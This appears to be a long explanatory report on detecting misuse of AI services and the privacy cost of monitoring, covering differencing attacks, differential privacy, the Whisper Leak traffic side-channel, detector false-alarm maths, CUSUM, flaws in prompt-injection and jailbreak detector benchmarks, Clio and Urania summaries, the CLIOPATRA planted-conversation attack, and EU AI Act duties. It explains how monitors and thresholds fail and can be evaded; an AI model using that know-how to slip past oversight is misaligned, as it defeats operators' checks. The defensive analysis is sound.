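Several replies that are harmless on their own can add up to a leak. One might mention that a patient drives a school bus, another that she lives in a particular village, and a third that she started treatment in March. *Early Detection of Re-Identification Risk in Multi-Turn Dialogues* (2026) points out that existing detectors miss this build-up because they examine each message separately. It proposes software that stores these details as the conversation proceeds and keeps the details from each participant separate.

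Statistics can leak in the same way. Suppose the assistant reports that the average methadone dose of a group of 20 patients is 62 mg. It then reports an average of 60 mg for the same group without Anna. Multiplying each average by the number of patients gives the total dose, so Anna's dose is

20 × 62 − 19 × 60 = 1,240 − 1,140 = 100 mg

Two answers can together reveal personal data that neither contains, even when nobody is attacking the system. A weekly report could show the average dose for 19 patients on Monday and for 20 on Friday, after Anna has joined, and a reader could work out her dose from the two averages. Rounding the averages to whole milligrams helps a little, because the reader could then only place her dose between about 80 and 120 mg.

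Many systems don't report statistics on small groups. With a minimum group size of ten, the assistant would reject a question about Anna alone but answer both questions above, because they cover 20 and 19 patients.

The system can also keep the list of patients behind each answer and refuse a question if its group differs from an earlier one by fewer than ten people. This would block the subtraction, but comparing groups in pairs is not enough. Suppose one answer covers ten patients, another covers ten different patients, and a third covers all 20 plus Anna. Any two of these groups differ by at least ten people, but the three answers together reveal her dose. The software therefore has to treat the answers as a set of equations and check whether a new one would let someone solve for a single patient's dose. It also has to include answers given to other users, because users could combine their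 answers.

A cumulative privacy budget does not require the operator to foresee harmful combinations. The system adds random noise to every answer so that each satisfies differential privacy with its own ε, and the values add up:

ε_total ≤ ε₁ + ε₂ + … + ε_k

If the clinic sets a total budget of 3 and each answer uses 0.5, the system can give six answers and must then stop. It can repeat a stored answer without using more of the budget, because the copy reveals nothing new. All users have to share the budget if they might pool what they learn. Renewing the budget every month weakens the guarantee, since 3 a month adds up to 36 in a year, and even ε = 8 doesn't usefully limit membership inference.

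The amount of noise depends on the size of the group. With a common method, the Laplace mechanism, the average size of the noise added to an average is

R / (n × ε)

where R is the range of possible values and n is the number of patients. If doses range from 0 to 200 mg and ε is 0.5, the noise for 20 patients averages 20 mg. Subtracting the two totals would then give Anna's dose with an average error of 600 mg, which protects her completely in practice. But the clinic would also find an average that is typically off by 20 mg nearly useless. For 2,000 patients the noise averages only 0.2 mg, so privacy budgets suit large hospital groups much better than small clinics. They also suit numerical answers better than chat, because there is no comparably simple way to add noise to a sentence.

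### Leaks through encrypted traffic

A system can also reveal what people discuss through the size and timing of its network traffic, even if it puts nothing sensitive in the wrong reply. Chatbots usually send a reply in small pieces as the model writes it. Encryption hides the words, but the size of each encrypted piece still depends on the length of the text inside. Someone watching the network, such as an internet provider or an employer, can record the sizes and timing.

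*Whisper Leak*, a Microsoft study (McDonald and Bar Or, 2025), tested whether these patterns reveal a conversation's topic. The researchers sent 28 language models 100 differently worded questions about whether money laundering is legal, each 100 times, along with 11,716 unrelated questions. They trained classifiers to recognise the topic from the encrypted traffic alone. For 17 of the models, they project that an observer could find 5% to 20% of the conversations on the topic with no false alarms, even if only one conversation in 10,000 was about it.

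The data are too limited to support the projection of no false alarms. Even if a classifier had made no errors on all 11,716 unrelated questions, its actual false positive rate could be as high as 0.026%, at 95% confidence. At that rate, a classifier that found 10% of the target conversations would have a precision of only about 4%. The experiment also covered only one topic. But the classifiers clearly picked up a signal, and even a suspicion that is usually wrong could hurt Anna if her employer learned that she might be asking about methadone.

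Content filters cannot detect this leak because the reply's text is exactly what it should be. The operator's logs will not show it either, because the observer only watches the encrypted traffic. McDonald and Bar Or tested adding random padding, sending several tokens at once and inserting dummy packets. Each countermeasure made the attack less effective, but none stopped it completely. An operator can measure how much still leaks by recording its own encrypted traffic and trying to classify it by topic.

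## How far can a detector's reported score be trusted?

Developers usually report what share of attacks their detector catches and how often it flags harmless traffic. An operator also needs to know the precision, the share of alarms that are real attacks, because it determines how much of the reviewers' time goes to waste. Precision depends on how common attacks are:

precision = π × TPR / (π × TPR + (1 − π) × FPR)

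where π is the share of requests that are attacks, TPR is the true positive rate and FPR is the false positive rate.

### Why most alarms are false

If a service receives a million requests a day and 100 of them are attacks, a detector with a true positive rate of 90% and a false positive rate of 1% raises 90 true alarms and about 10,000 false ones. Its precision is therefore 0.9%. If each alarm takes five minutes to check, the operator needs about 105 full-time reviewers.

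| True positive rate | False positive rate | True alarms per day | False alarms per day | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 1% | 90 | 9,999 | 0.9% |
| 100% | 1% | 100 | 9,999 | 1.0% |
| 90% | 0.05% | 90 | 500 | 15% |
| 90% | 0.01% | 90 | 100 | 47% |

Catching every attack would barely improve precision, because nearly all the alarms come from the 999,900 harmless requests. Lowering the false positive rate to 0.05%, the flag rate that Cunningham and colleagues measured on live traffic, would reduce the number of reviewers needed to about six.

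In 2000, Stefan Axelsson made this argument about detecting computer intrusions. *Base-Rate Fallacy Redux and a Deep Dive Review in Cybersecurity* (2022) argues that the field still has no clear understanding of how low a false positive rate has to be.

Benchmarks can hide the problem because they contain far more attacks than real traffic does. On a test set that is half attacks, the detector in the first row would have a precision of 98.9%. *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark* (Pramod, Oldfield and Bibi, 2026) therefore avoids scores that depend on how common attacks are, and reports the true positive rate at a fixed false positive rate. But its false positive limit, 10% of harmless conversations, is far too high for a busy service. Applied to each request in the example, it would allow about 100,000 false alarms a day.

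Comparisons between benchmark and live results are rare, since few of the tools that Naveed and colleagues reviewed had been evaluated in production. *ADR* (Li, Hu and colleagues, 2026) provides one for a detector that watches the AI agents used by Uber's staff. On the paper's benchmark, the detector caught 28 of 42 attacks and raised no false alarms on 260 harmless tasks. In live use, analysts judged 49% of its alerts to be false. Another 17% were correct detections of harmless activity, mostly by Uber's security testers, and 34% were real problems.

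The two results are compatible. With no false alarms in 260 tasks, the actual false positive rate could still be as high as 1.1% at 95% confidence, which would mean over 100 false alarms a day in Uber's 10,000 daily sessions. The live precision of 34% is higher than in the example because the most common real problem was staff exposing passwords and other credentials, which happens much more often than attacks.

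### Requiring several flags from one account

An operator can discard many false alarms by waiting until the same account has several flags. Suppose the million requests come from 50,000 accounts that send 20 each, and five of those accounts send all 100 attacks. The operator investigates an account only if the detector flags at least three of its 20 requests. If each harmless request has an independent 1% chance of a flag, the probability that a harmless account reaches three is

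1 − 0.99²⁰ − 20 × 0.01 × 0.99¹⁹ − 190 × 0.01² × 0.99¹⁸ ≈ 0.1%

The three subtracted terms are the probabilities of no flags, one flag and two flags. About 50 harmless accounts a day would reach the threshold. An attacker would almost certainly reach it even if the detector flagged only half of their requests, since the chance of fewer than three flags in 20 requests would be 0.02%. Reviewers would have about 55 accounts to check instead of 10,000 requests, and precision would be about 9%.

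These figures depend on the flags being independent, which they often aren't in practice. For example, the detector could flag 20% of the harmless requests from 5% of accounts, such as those of biology students, and none from the rest. The average would still be 1%, but each of those accounts would have a 79% chance of reaching three flags. The operator would investigate about 2,000 harmless accounts a day, 40 times the predicted number, all belonging to the same group of people.

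*Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) explains that Anthropic deliberately launched the model with classifiers that blocked almost all biology queries, so people with ordinary questions about lab results or symptoms were sent to a weaker model. An update in August reduced these cases by about 85%. Anthropic says the new classifier still generally triggers on harmful content, but it published no detection rate, so outsiders can't tell whether the update also let more attacks through.

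False alarms also cluster in other kinds of monitoring. *Explainable Adaptive Zero Trust Framework for AWS with Adversarial Robustness Evaluation* (2026) traced about 90% of the false alarms on cloud accounts to three causes: travel abroad, automated software deployment and administrators working after hours. Separate rules for these cases reduced the false positive rate from 6.7% to 4.1%.

False positives also accumulate on shared accounts. If 500 hospital staff use one account to send 10,000 requests a day, a 1% false positive rate produces about 100 flags a day, far above any threshold meant for one person. According to OpenAI's *Cybersecurity checks*, the company temporarily restricts access when suspicious activity exceeds certain thresholds. A business that doesn't give OpenAI a separate identifier for each user may lose access for the whole organisation. If the business provides these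 identifiers, OpenAI may restrict only the user concerned, after warnings and human review.

Combining several detectors also works only if they make different mistakes. *Demystifying Detectors Guarding Agent Skill Hubs* (2026) found that detectors screening downloadable skills for AI agents often produced false positives for similar reasons. For example, an instruction not to ask the user's permission before starting phase 3 of a task looks like an attempt to bypass permissions, though it only keeps the task moving. In *Benchmarking and Exploring the Capabilities of LLMs for Attack Investigations* (2026), by contrast, five language models that searched security logs produced 37 distinct false positives, and only one came from more than one model. Requiring two models to agree would have removed the other 36, but also any real attack that only one model found. An operator should measure how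 often its detectors share false positives on its own traffic before treating their agreement as strong evidence.

### Sequential tests

Counting flags in a fixed window ignores how close together they are, and an attack may begin in one window and continue in the next. A sequential test updates its evidence after every request and can raise an alarm at any time. The best-known is the cumulative sum test, or CUSUM, which E. S. Page published in 1954. In the form given by *Unveiling the Entropy Dynamics of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2026), it starts at S₀ = 0 and calculates

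Sₜ = max(0, Sₜ₋₁ + Zₜ), where Zₜ = log(f₁(xₜ) / f₀(xₜ))

Here xₜ is the latest observation, f₁ is its probability during an attack and f₀ is its probability in normal use. The test raises an alarm when S reaches a threshold h. Because S can't fall below zero, months of harmless requests from an account can't offset a later attack.

In the example, the detector flags half of an attacker's requests and 1% of anyone else's. A flag therefore adds ln(0.5/0.01) = 3.9 to the sum, and an unflagged request subtracts 0.7. With h = 10, if an account's first four requests are flagged, unflagged, flagged and flagged, its sums are 3.9, 3.2, 7.1 and 11.1, and the alarm goes off at the fourth request. After a single false flag, the sum returns to zero within six unflagged requests.

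A higher threshold h produces fewer false alarms but delays the detection of an attack. If harmless requests are independent and the assumed probabilities are right, the average wait for a false alarm is at least eʰ requests, or about 22,000 for h = 10. That is at most about 45 false alarms per million requests. The test would detect the attacker after about seven requests on average.

This guarantee fails for the biology students. Their sum rises by 3.9 on 20% of requests and falls by 0.7 on the rest (unless it is already at zero), so it grows by about 0.24 per request on average and will eventually reach any threshold. The guarantee can also fail when conditions change. *Sequential RF Fingerprinting for AIS* (2026), which used the method to recognise ships by their radio transmitters, found that the promised false alarm rate did not hold from one day to the next. Operators therefore need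 to set the threshold using several days or weeks of real traffic, and check it again when their users or product change.

CUSUM can also add up weak signals within one conversation. *SafeDream* (2026) converts each turn's risk score to log-odds and subtracts the average for harmless conversations. A conversation that moves gradually towards a forbidden request may then raise an alarm even if no single turn would on its own.

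### Why laboratory scores are too high

Researchers often split one collection of examples at random into training and test data, which puts near-copies of the training attacks in the test data. *Prompt Injection Detection using DeBERTa-v3* (2026) reported 100% accuracy on a random split, in which 70% of the test prompts shared their first 50 characters with a training prompt. Accuracy fell to 75.5% when the training data excluded three types of attack.

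A classifier can also learn to recognise the source of a prompt. *When Benchmarks Lie* (Fomin, 2026) combined 18 prompt collections, six of which contained only attacks and five only harmless text. For those 11, identifying the collection is enough to give the right answer, and Fomin found that a classifier could identify the collection with up to 96.6% accuracy. An attack detector had an AUC of 0.996 on a standard test but 0.912 on collections it had not seen in training. Across four language models, the gap was between 8.0 and 16.5 percentage points, and standard techniques for improving generalisation did not close it.

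Benchmarks also tend to contain too few harmless prompts that resemble attacks. NotInject, a test set that *Confidently Wrong* (2026) uses, is meant to correct this with harmless prompts that contain words typical of injections. Live traffic can contain many harmless prompts that look like attacks. Anthropic says its cybersecurity classifiers may mistakenly block benign uses such as log analysis, security training and the study of captured malware. At Uber, many false alarms came from long sessions in which an agent analysed a large body of code.

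Even a detector that ranks prompts well can perform badly if its threshold was set on prompts unlike those it will monitor. In *Beyond AUROC*, Tehabsim, Al-Housani and colleagues (2026) tested four detectors that read a language model's internal signals, using four open models and 12 families of jailbreaks. When each threshold was set to flag 5% of a curated collection of harmless instructions, one detector, MTK, flagged 12% to 27% of harmless prompts from real users, depending on the model. Resetting the threshold on real prompts brought the false positive rate back to about 5%, but on Llama-2 it also reduced MTK's average detection rate from 97% to 57%. When the false positive rate was limited to 1%, no detector had an average detection rate above 42% on any model.

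This was hard to predict from the AUC. On Llama-3, MTK had an AUC of 0.918 for one family of jailbreaks but caught only 0.2% of them at the threshold that flags 5% of harmless prompts. This is possible because an attack can score higher than 92% of harmless prompts and still fall below that threshold. The tested models are small and old, so the rates may not apply to current ones, but the same thing can happen with any detector whose developers report only an AUC.

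In live use, the attacks a detector misses go unlabeled. A detector that catches 90 of 100 attacks gives its operator the same 90 true alarms as one that catches 90 of 1,000. The operator can measure precision by reviewing the alarms, but can't tell from them how many attacks got through.

Attackers who know how a detector works often get past it, so a score measured on recorded attacks probably overstates the protection the detector gives.

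### Better tests

Researchers can measure how well a detector handles new attacks by withholding one family of attacks at a time from the training data and testing on that family. They should report each result separately, because an average can hide a family that the detector misses entirely. *Detecting and Mitigating Query-Based System Prompt Leakage Attacks* (2026) used this method on a detector of attempts to extract a system's confidential instructions. The detector caught 99.98% of attacks from unseen families and raised no false alarms. This is strong evidence that it generalises between those families, but each test had only about 1,000 harmless prompts, so the true false positive rate could be as high as 0.3%, or 3,000 false alarms per million harmless requests.

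An operator should repeat these tests after every change to the detector. When Tehabsim and colleagues added examples of the missed jailbreak family to MTK's reference data, detection of that family on Llama-3 rose from 0.2% to 100%, but average detection of the other 11 families fell from 79% to 73%. On Mistral, the same change reduced the average for the other families from 47% to 10% and also reduced detection of the targeted family.

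The timing of an alarm matters too, because a stolen file can't be recalled. Pramod and colleagues count a detection only if it comes after an agent's first harmful step and before the attacker achieves their goal. In their prompt injection tests, that interval was typically only two messages long. In tests where a user split a harmful goal into innocent-looking requests, some monitors distinguished harmful conversations from harmless ones well (AUC 0.95), but all the monitors timed their alarms poorly.

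Operators should measure false positive rates on their own traffic in shadow mode. They should also calculate the rate for each large group of users, since a low average can hide a group that the detector flags constantly. At a true rate of 0.05%, a sample of 100,000 harmless requests would produce about 50 false alarms, give or take seven, which is precise enough for most decisions.

Measuring the detection rate in live use requires planted attacks. Uber held an internal hacking exercise and also recreated a published attack on AI agents, and its detector caught both. Two tests are too few to estimate the overall rate well. If an operator plants 100 varied attacks and the detector catches 90, the true rate for attacks of that kind is probably between 82% and 95%. Reviewers should not know in advance which alarms come from planted attacks, but the operator has to keep a secret list so that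 it can exclude those alarms when it calculates precision.

Planted attacks can only represent methods the operator knows about. To look for other methods, reviewers can read a random sample of unflagged requests. In the example, the detector misses 10 attacks a day among about 990,000 unflagged requests. Reviewers who read 10,000 of them would have a 10% chance of finding any missed attacks. If they found none, the detector could still be missing nearly 300, and its true positive rate could be as low as 23% instead of 90%.

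Stratified sampling makes better use of the reviewers' time. The operator sorts the unflagged requests by suspicion score, samples the most suspicious ones more heavily, and corrects for this when estimating the total. Sorting with a poor classifier makes the estimate less precise, but according to *Operationalizing content moderation "accuracy" in the Digital Services Act* (2023), the estimate stays unbiased because people make the final judgement on each case.

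If the most suspicious 1% of unflagged requests (9,900) contain eight of the 10 missed attacks, reviewers who read 5,000 of those requests would find about four attacks and could estimate that the group contains eight. Another 5,000 requests drawn from the remaining 980,000 would almost certainly contain no attacks, but that result could not rule out nearly 600 attacks among the 980,000. Human review therefore works well for missed attacks that the sorting classifier ranks as suspicious, but badly for those that look ordinary to it. Sorting with a different kind of detector from the one under test would give reviewers a better chance of finding these ordinary-looking attacks.

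### Is an imperfect detector worth having?

A detector that misses half of all attacks can still be useful against someone who has to try repeatedly. If each attempt has an independent 50% chance of being flagged, the chance that ten attempts all go unflagged is about 0.1%. Detectors also force attackers to spend time looking for a method that works, as happened in Cunningham and colleagues' tests.

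One suspicious account can also lead investigators to a much larger operation. OpenAI banned a ChatGPT account linked to a person associated with Chinese law enforcement, and the account's activity revealed a well-funded covert campaign against critics and opponents in China and abroad. To help expose an operation like this, a detector needs to catch only one request, as long as the system's operator has kept enough records to investigate the rest.

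Relying on a detector is more dangerous when an attacker needs to succeed only once. Uber's system found hundreds of exposed credentials, but its alerts often appeared after the credentials had left the company, and there were more of these alerts than staff could review. Uber therefore added a simple pattern check that blocks credentials before an employee's prompt reaches the AI tool. It blocked 206 real credentials and raised six false alarms, a precision of 97.2%. Credentials have recognisable formats, but Li and colleagues note that such checks fail against attacks recognisable only from their context.

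An operator can accept more false alarms when the response to a flag is mild. Sending a wrongly flagged request to a weaker model, as Anthropic does, causes much less trouble than suspending a hospital's account. Anthropic describes its classifiers as one part of its protection, alongside access controls, safety training and later analysis of logs.

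## Does monitoring create privacy risks of its own?

Many methods for catching attackers depend on long, detailed records of what people did. Stateful detection compares each query with earlier ones, and tracing a planted instruction requires prompts, retrieved documents and tool calls from weeks before. In the clinic, these records include every question Anna has asked the assistant about methadone. An intruder or a curious employee could read them, and a court could order the clinic to hand them over.

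Rao and colleagues list the conflict between monitoring and privacy among the barriers that affect every kind of monitoring. One workshop participant said it was difficult to respect users' privacy while keeping the system transparent. Removing names may not be enough to protect users. Rao and colleagues cite a warning that timestamps and details of an AI agent's activities in incident reports could help a third party identify its user. They also cite a legal obstacle: activity logs may contain personal data that a company can't share without consent. Two companies attacked by the same person may therefore be unable to compare their records.

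### The ChatGPT logs in court

The New York Times sued OpenAI and Microsoft in late 2023 for using its articles to build their AI systems, and other publishers joined later. ChatGPT's logs became evidence because they could show how the system used copyrighted news. A court order required OpenAI to keep output logs it would otherwise have deleted. That duty ended on September 26, 2025, according to TechRound.

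The publishers also asked for conversations, initially 120 million, and OpenAI offered 20 million, according to The Decoder (2025). OpenAI argued that 99.99% of the requested conversations had nothing to do with the case, which would leave about 2,000 relevant ones among 20 million. It proposed to search for conversations involving the publishers and hand over only those. Magistrate Judge Ona Wang rejected this and ordered OpenAI to produce all 20 million with identifying details removed. She found that OpenAI had not shown how users' privacy was at risk, since identifiers would be removed and a protective order was in place, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Again Fails to Halt Disclosure of 20 Million ChatGPT Logs* (2025). District Judge Sidney Stein affirmed the decision in January 2026, according to MLex's *OpenAI must produce 20m anonymized ChatGPT conversations to news outlets* (2026).

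The protective order matters as much as removing identifiers. Lermen and colleagues' results suggest that a stranger with the 20 million conversations could identify some of the people in them, even with the names removed.

In March, Wang ordered OpenAI to produce another 88 million output logs, dating from before it installed a filter to stop recitation of protected texts, according to Bloomberg Law's *New York Times Wins Bid for OpenAI President's Diary in IP Suit* (2026). In July, the publishers asked the court to punish OpenAI for withholding datasets and logs, according to O'Brien and Noveck (2026) in *News outlets urge a judge to sanction OpenAI*. The motion also accuses the company of deleting conversation logs, according to Law360's *OpenAI Accused Of Hiding Evidence In NYT Copyright Fight*. In early November, the publishers were still waiting for a summary judgment ruling, a decision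 without a full trial, according to Rijo (2026) in *OpenAI quotes 20 briefs, US government included, against New York Times*.

The case shows that a court may demand far more of an operator's logs than the dispute seems to need, and only data the operator never stored is certain to be safe from such a demand. But deleting logs after a lawsuit has begun can bring accusations of destroying evidence, so the operator has to set its deletion rules beforehand.

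### Storing less

The clinic can remove identifiers before it writes anything to the log. Software replaces names and phone numbers in the text with placeholders, and replaces each account name with a code from a hash function. An ordinary hash doesn't protect short identifiers such as phone numbers, because a computer that tries a billion hashes a second could hash all ten billion ten-digit numbers in ten seconds and match each code to its number. The software should mix a secret key into the hash and store the key elsewhere. With the same key, an account always gets the same code, so detectors can still link its queries. Changing the key every month protects users better but makes one account's three-month campaign look like the work of three unrelated accounts.

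Redaction can also delete evidence of an attack. In the clinic's planted referral letter, the strongest clue was an email address that the doctor had never mentioned. Investigators can't tell from a log that shows only "[email]" where the patient list was going or which other letters contained the same address. Replacing the address with its keyed hash would let them match it across letters without seeing it.

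Some detectors don't need to keep the text of queries. Blacklight compares fingerprints, so an operator could store the fingerprints and delete the queries. Someone who stole the log would then get only fingerprints. If they already had a copy of a document, though, they could compute its fingerprint and check whether it was in the log, unless the fingerprints also used a secret key. The drawback of deleting the queries is that the operator can't analyse them again later. If researchers describe a new kind of jailbreak in June, the operator can't search May's requests for it. An investigator also can't tell whether 500 similar fingerprints came from an attack or from a hospital's standard form.

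Keeping logs for only a short time limits how much a thief or a court can obtain, but it makes slow attacks harder to detect. At ten queries a day, a membership inference attack of 5,000 queries takes 500 days, and a 30-day log never contains more than 300 of them. The intruders at Binance spent months inside, so a 30-day log would no longer have covered the beginning of the attack.

Many operators could reasonably keep flagged requests longer than the rest. Suppose an attacker sends ten queries a day for 500 days, and a detector flags 5% of them and 1% of harmless queries. The archive of flagged requests would then hold about 250 from the attacker and 50 from an equally busy honest account. But a service with a million requests a day would add about 10,000 harmless requests to the archive every day. Most of the people in it would be innocent, and many would be there because they had asked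 about drugs, biology or computer security.

Splitting access between two teams limits what any one employee can see. An analyst reviews flagged text with account names replaced by codes. A second team holds the key that links codes to accounts, and reveals an identity only for a recorded reason. This slows urgent cases. It also makes it harder to notice that several accounts share a payment card, unless the software also stores a keyed code for each card. The split offers little protection against a court, which can order the operator to produce both the log and the key.

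### Clio: reading summaries instead of conversations

Anthropic built Clio to study how people use Claude without having staff read their conversations. Tamkin, McCain and colleagues (2024), in *Clio*, describe four layers of protection:

1. A language model summarises each conversation and leaves out private details.
2. Software groups similar summaries into clusters and drops any cluster with too few accounts or conversations.
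3. A model writes a title and description for each remaining cluster, again without private details.
4. Another model audits the descriptions and removes any that contain private information.

Analysts using Clio see only the final descriptions and counts of conversation clusters. When Tamkin and colleagues ran it on 19,476 synthetic conversations with known topics, it reconstructed the mix of topics with 94% accuracy. An audit based on 5,000 real conversations found no clusters with private information. Analysing 100,000 conversations cost about $49.

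The size threshold is a serious weakness when the goal is to catch attackers. With a minimum of 50 conversations, Clio does not show a cluster of 49, even if all 49 are about building a weapon. Tamkin and colleagues acknowledge that Clio is not useful for finding a single example of extreme misuse.

Anthropic therefore changes the system when it looks for abuse. Safety runs omit two of Clio's four protections, the size thresholds and the final audit, and authorised staff can link the results to accounts. If a cluster looks suspicious, a small group of these staff may read the flagged conversations. With those protections off, Clio exposed a network of accounts that generated text for manipulating search engines, although no single conversation broke the rules. It also revealed harmless material that Anthropic's other classifiers had wrongly flagged, such as combat statistics for Dungeons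 & Dragons. Anthropic's *How does Clio analyze usage patterns while protecting user data* says that employees get no access to raw conversations, but that assurance covers the research use, not these investigations.

Mistakes are also harder to find when nobody reads the conversations. Anthropic's *Enabling independent research on how people use Claude* (August 2026) reports that when outside researchers used the tool, now called Anthropic Insights, poorly worded questions produced misleading categories that nobody could check against the conversations. Anthropic also warns that cluster descriptions sometimes overstate safety problems, so an alarming cluster title is only a reason to investigate.

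### Can the summaries leak?

*CanaryBench* (2026) tested this by planting unique strings in 3,000 synthetic conversations and looking for them in the cluster summaries. It reports that combining a minimum cluster size of 25 with pattern-based redaction reduced the measured leakage to zero. But the test counted only exact copies, so it would have missed a summary that revealed Anna's diagnosis in different words.

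*CLIOPATRA* (Annamalai, De Cristofaro and Kairouz, 2026) reports a harder test on a local copy of Clio. The researchers added synthetic medical conversations to real ones from the WildChat collection, then simulated an attacker who plants conversations so that the summaries reveal a target's disease. The attacker knew the target's age, gender and one symptom. In samples of 1,000 conversations, the attacker named a disease in 65% of cases with one family of models and was almost always right. With Claude models, the attacker named a disease in 17% of cases and was right every time.

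The attack became much less effective on larger samples. With 100,000 conversations and Claude models, it succeeded against two of the 100 targets, even though the attacker now knew five symptoms. Exposing two people is still a failure for a system that is supposed to protect everyone.

Annamalai and colleagues tested the model that audits summaries on 163 summaries from which they had extracted a disease, and it rejected none. It gave more than half of them the best possible privacy score, on grounds such as age and gender being common information. It judged each detail separately and did not account for the attacker combining them.

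Anthropic's *Appendix to "Enabling independent research on how people use Claude"* (2026) argues that planting conversations is impractical because an attacker would not know when a study was taking place or what questions it covered, and the planted conversations would have to get through random sampling and human review. It also reports that privacy specialists at Imperial College London spent two weeks trying to re-identify users from the published clusters and identified nobody. They linked one cluster to a popular open-source project, and Anthropic plans to raise the minimum cluster sizes substantially.

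Annamalai and colleagues reply that the audit did not test their attack, because Anthropic's threat model assumes an attacker who uses only published results. They add that outside researchers, or people who know them, could learn about a study in advance. They are right about the audit, but random sampling is stronger protection than their reply suggests. If a study draws 250,000 conversations from 100 million, a particular conversation has a one in 400 chance of being included, and an attacker can't improve that chance by planting more conversations. The risk is greater for someone like Anna, who may have discussed her treatment in dozens of conversations.

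### Summaries with a mathematical guarantee

Google's *Urania* (Liu, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) replaces Clio's informal protections with differential privacy. Like Clio, it begins by having a model summarise each conversation, but it adds random noise when it calculates the centres of the clusters and counts their members. For each cluster that is large enough, a model picks up to five keywords from a fixed list for each sampled conversation. The software adds noise to the keyword counts and keeps the most frequent keywords. Another model then writes the cluster's description from those keywords alone, so an instruction planted in a conversation can do little more than change the up to five keywords picked for it.

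The guarantee costs a great deal of detail. Liu and colleagues measured how many of the topics found by a simplified version of Clio also appeared in Urania's summaries. The table adds up the privacy budgets of the separate steps:

| Total ε | Topics recovered |
|---|---|
| No privacy protection | 91% |
| 17 | 72% |
| 14 | 46% |
| 8 | 27% |
| 5 | 8% |

Even at ε = 5, an attack could identify up to about 15% of members at a false positive rate of 0.1%. Urania's summaries also became vague. It filed a question about whether the assistant spoke Russian under "AI-Powered Applications and Open Source Technology", while the simplified Clio filed it under "Russian Language Support and Communication". An operator looking for a new kind of attack would have the same trouble, because a fixed keyword list is unlikely to contain the right words. According to *SHIP* (2026), existing private methods also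 mostly count one attribute at a time, so they can miss a campaign that stands out only by a combination of attributes, such as new accounts with the same narrow interest.

The evidence that Urania leaks less than Clio is mixed. In Liu and colleagues' own test, an attacker trying to detect one sensitive conversation had an AUC of 0.53 against Urania and 0.58 against a simplified Clio. With only 200 runs, that difference could easily be chance. Annamalai and colleagues' attack gives clearer evidence. Every disease the attacker named was correct against Clio, but only 15% to 51% were correct against Urania at ε = 25, depending on the models, even though such a large ε provides almost no formal privacy guarantee. At ε = 50, the attack was again fully accurate with one family of models.

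Much stronger privacy guarantees are possible when the data set is large and the questions are broad. *How are viral trends different from educational and commercial uses* (Tucker-Ray, Swanberg and colleagues, 2026) used Urania on 2.1 million Gemini conversations about images, with a total ε of at most 0.04. The study also dropped clusters of fewer than 50 conversations, but could still report, for example, that nearly 80% of the conversations in viral and social clusters involved pictures of people.

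The formula that protects users at this setting also limits detection. Suppose a report would falsely warn of an attack 0.1% of the time. If someone then adds a real campaign of 50 conversations, the chance of a warning can rise to at most

e^(50 × 0.04) × 0.1% ≈ 0.74%

No algorithm could overcome this limit without using more of the privacy budget. The formula does not rule out reliable detection of campaigns with more than about 170 conversations. Private summaries are therefore suited to measuring large trends, but finding a lone attacker requires access to individual records.

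The guarantee also applies to each conversation separately, so for a person with 100 conversations the effective ε is 100 times larger, or 4 instead of 0.04. It also covers only what the operator publishes. Google still holds the original conversations, which a thief could steal or a court could demand.

### Customers who are promised that nothing is stored

Some businesses use AI only if the provider keeps none of their data. Tamkin and colleagues report that Anthropic excludes certain accounts from Clio's safety runs, including trusted organisations with such "zero retention" agreements. A provider can still check each of these customers' requests as it passes through and block harmful ones. But it can't compare a request with last week's, search old traffic for a newly discovered attack, or help a customer reconstruct how a planted instruction worked.

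The provider therefore has to rely more on checking customers before it signs the agreement. The customer has to keep its own logs and so takes on the privacy risk. Storing fingerprints might restore some detection, but it could break the promise to store nothing, depending on how the contract is worded. A customer who was told that nothing is stored could reasonably object to fingerprints that show whether a particular letter passed through.

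### Should anyone read the conversations?

The argument for inspecting logs is that some abuse can't be detected any other way. Tamkin and colleagues argue that tests before release can't anticipate every use. The search engine network supports their argument, because each of its conversations was harmless on its own. People whose records an attacker is extracting also have a privacy interest, and a provider that refuses to look at its logs leaves them unprotected.

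The argument against inspection is that it affects everyone, whether or not anything leaks. Tamkin and colleagues concede that some users may find Clio invasive and lose trust. If Anna knows that the clinic examines her questions, she may not ask whether her dose is safe with another drug, and the logs won't show that she held back. Aggregated results can also reveal something sensitive about a small community without identifying any of its members.

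Much of the disagreement is about whether software inspects a conversation if it reads it but keeps nothing and shows it to nobody. People who see the harm in human curiosity or stored records will accept automated checks fairly easily, but those who see it in the loss of a place to speak freely will not, because users can't verify what the software keeps. Attacks are also so rare that reading everything would mean reading thousands of harmless requests for each attack. This is a strong argument against routine human reading, but a weaker one against a person opening a conversation after several independent warnings. Users could judge the practice better if operators published how many conversations their staff open and how many of those turn out to involve abuse.

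## What does the law require operators to detect and report?

The European Union's law specifically on attacks against AI systems does not yet bind most operators, but an older privacy law already does, and it can require them to report a leak within 72 hours. The United States has no general equivalent of either, only separate rules for particular states, industries and kinds of data.

### The EU AI Act

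Most of the AI Act's monitoring duties apply to "high-risk" systems. These include AI in regulated products such as medical devices, and AI for uses the Act lists, such as hiring, credit scoring and triaging emergency patients. The Act divides the duties between providers, who develop a system or sell it under their own name, and deployers, such as hospitals, who use it.

Article 15 requires high-risk systems to resist outsiders who try to change their behaviour. Where appropriate, providers must take measures to prevent, detect and respond to data poisoning, tampering with pretrained components, adversarial examples and "confidentiality attacks". The Act does not define the last term, but membership inference and training data extraction fit it naturally. Article 15 does not name prompt injection, though the general duty to resist manipulation should cover it.

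Article 12 requires a high-risk system to log events automatically. It gives the logs' purposes, such as identifying risks, but specifies their contents only for remote biometric identification. A log that omits the text of prompts might therefore comply and still be useless for tracing a planted instruction. Providers and deployers must keep any logs they control for at least six months, unless other law provides otherwise. Logs kept for only six months would not cover all of an attack spread over 500 days.

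Under Article 72, providers must collect and analyse data on how a system performs throughout its life. Article 73 requires them to report serious incidents, which include deaths, serious harm to health and violations of laws that protect fundamental rights. The normal deadline is 15 days after the provider becomes aware of the incident, or 10 days if someone has died.

Much of the published guidance gives outdated dates for these duties, because the EU amended the Act in July 2026. The high-risk obligations moved back by 16 months for listed uses and by 12 months for regulated products, according to the website *Digital Omnibus on AI*. The amending regulation on EUR-Lex, the EU's official law database, postpones only the first three sections of Chapter III. Articles 72 and 73 are in a later chapter, so their dates did not change:

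| Duty | Who has it | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Resist and detect attacks (Article 15) | Providers of high-risk systems | Postponed to December 2, 2027 for listed uses and August 2, 2028 for regulated products |
| Keep logs (Articles 12, 19 and 26) | Providers and deployers of high-risk systems | Postponed to the same dates |
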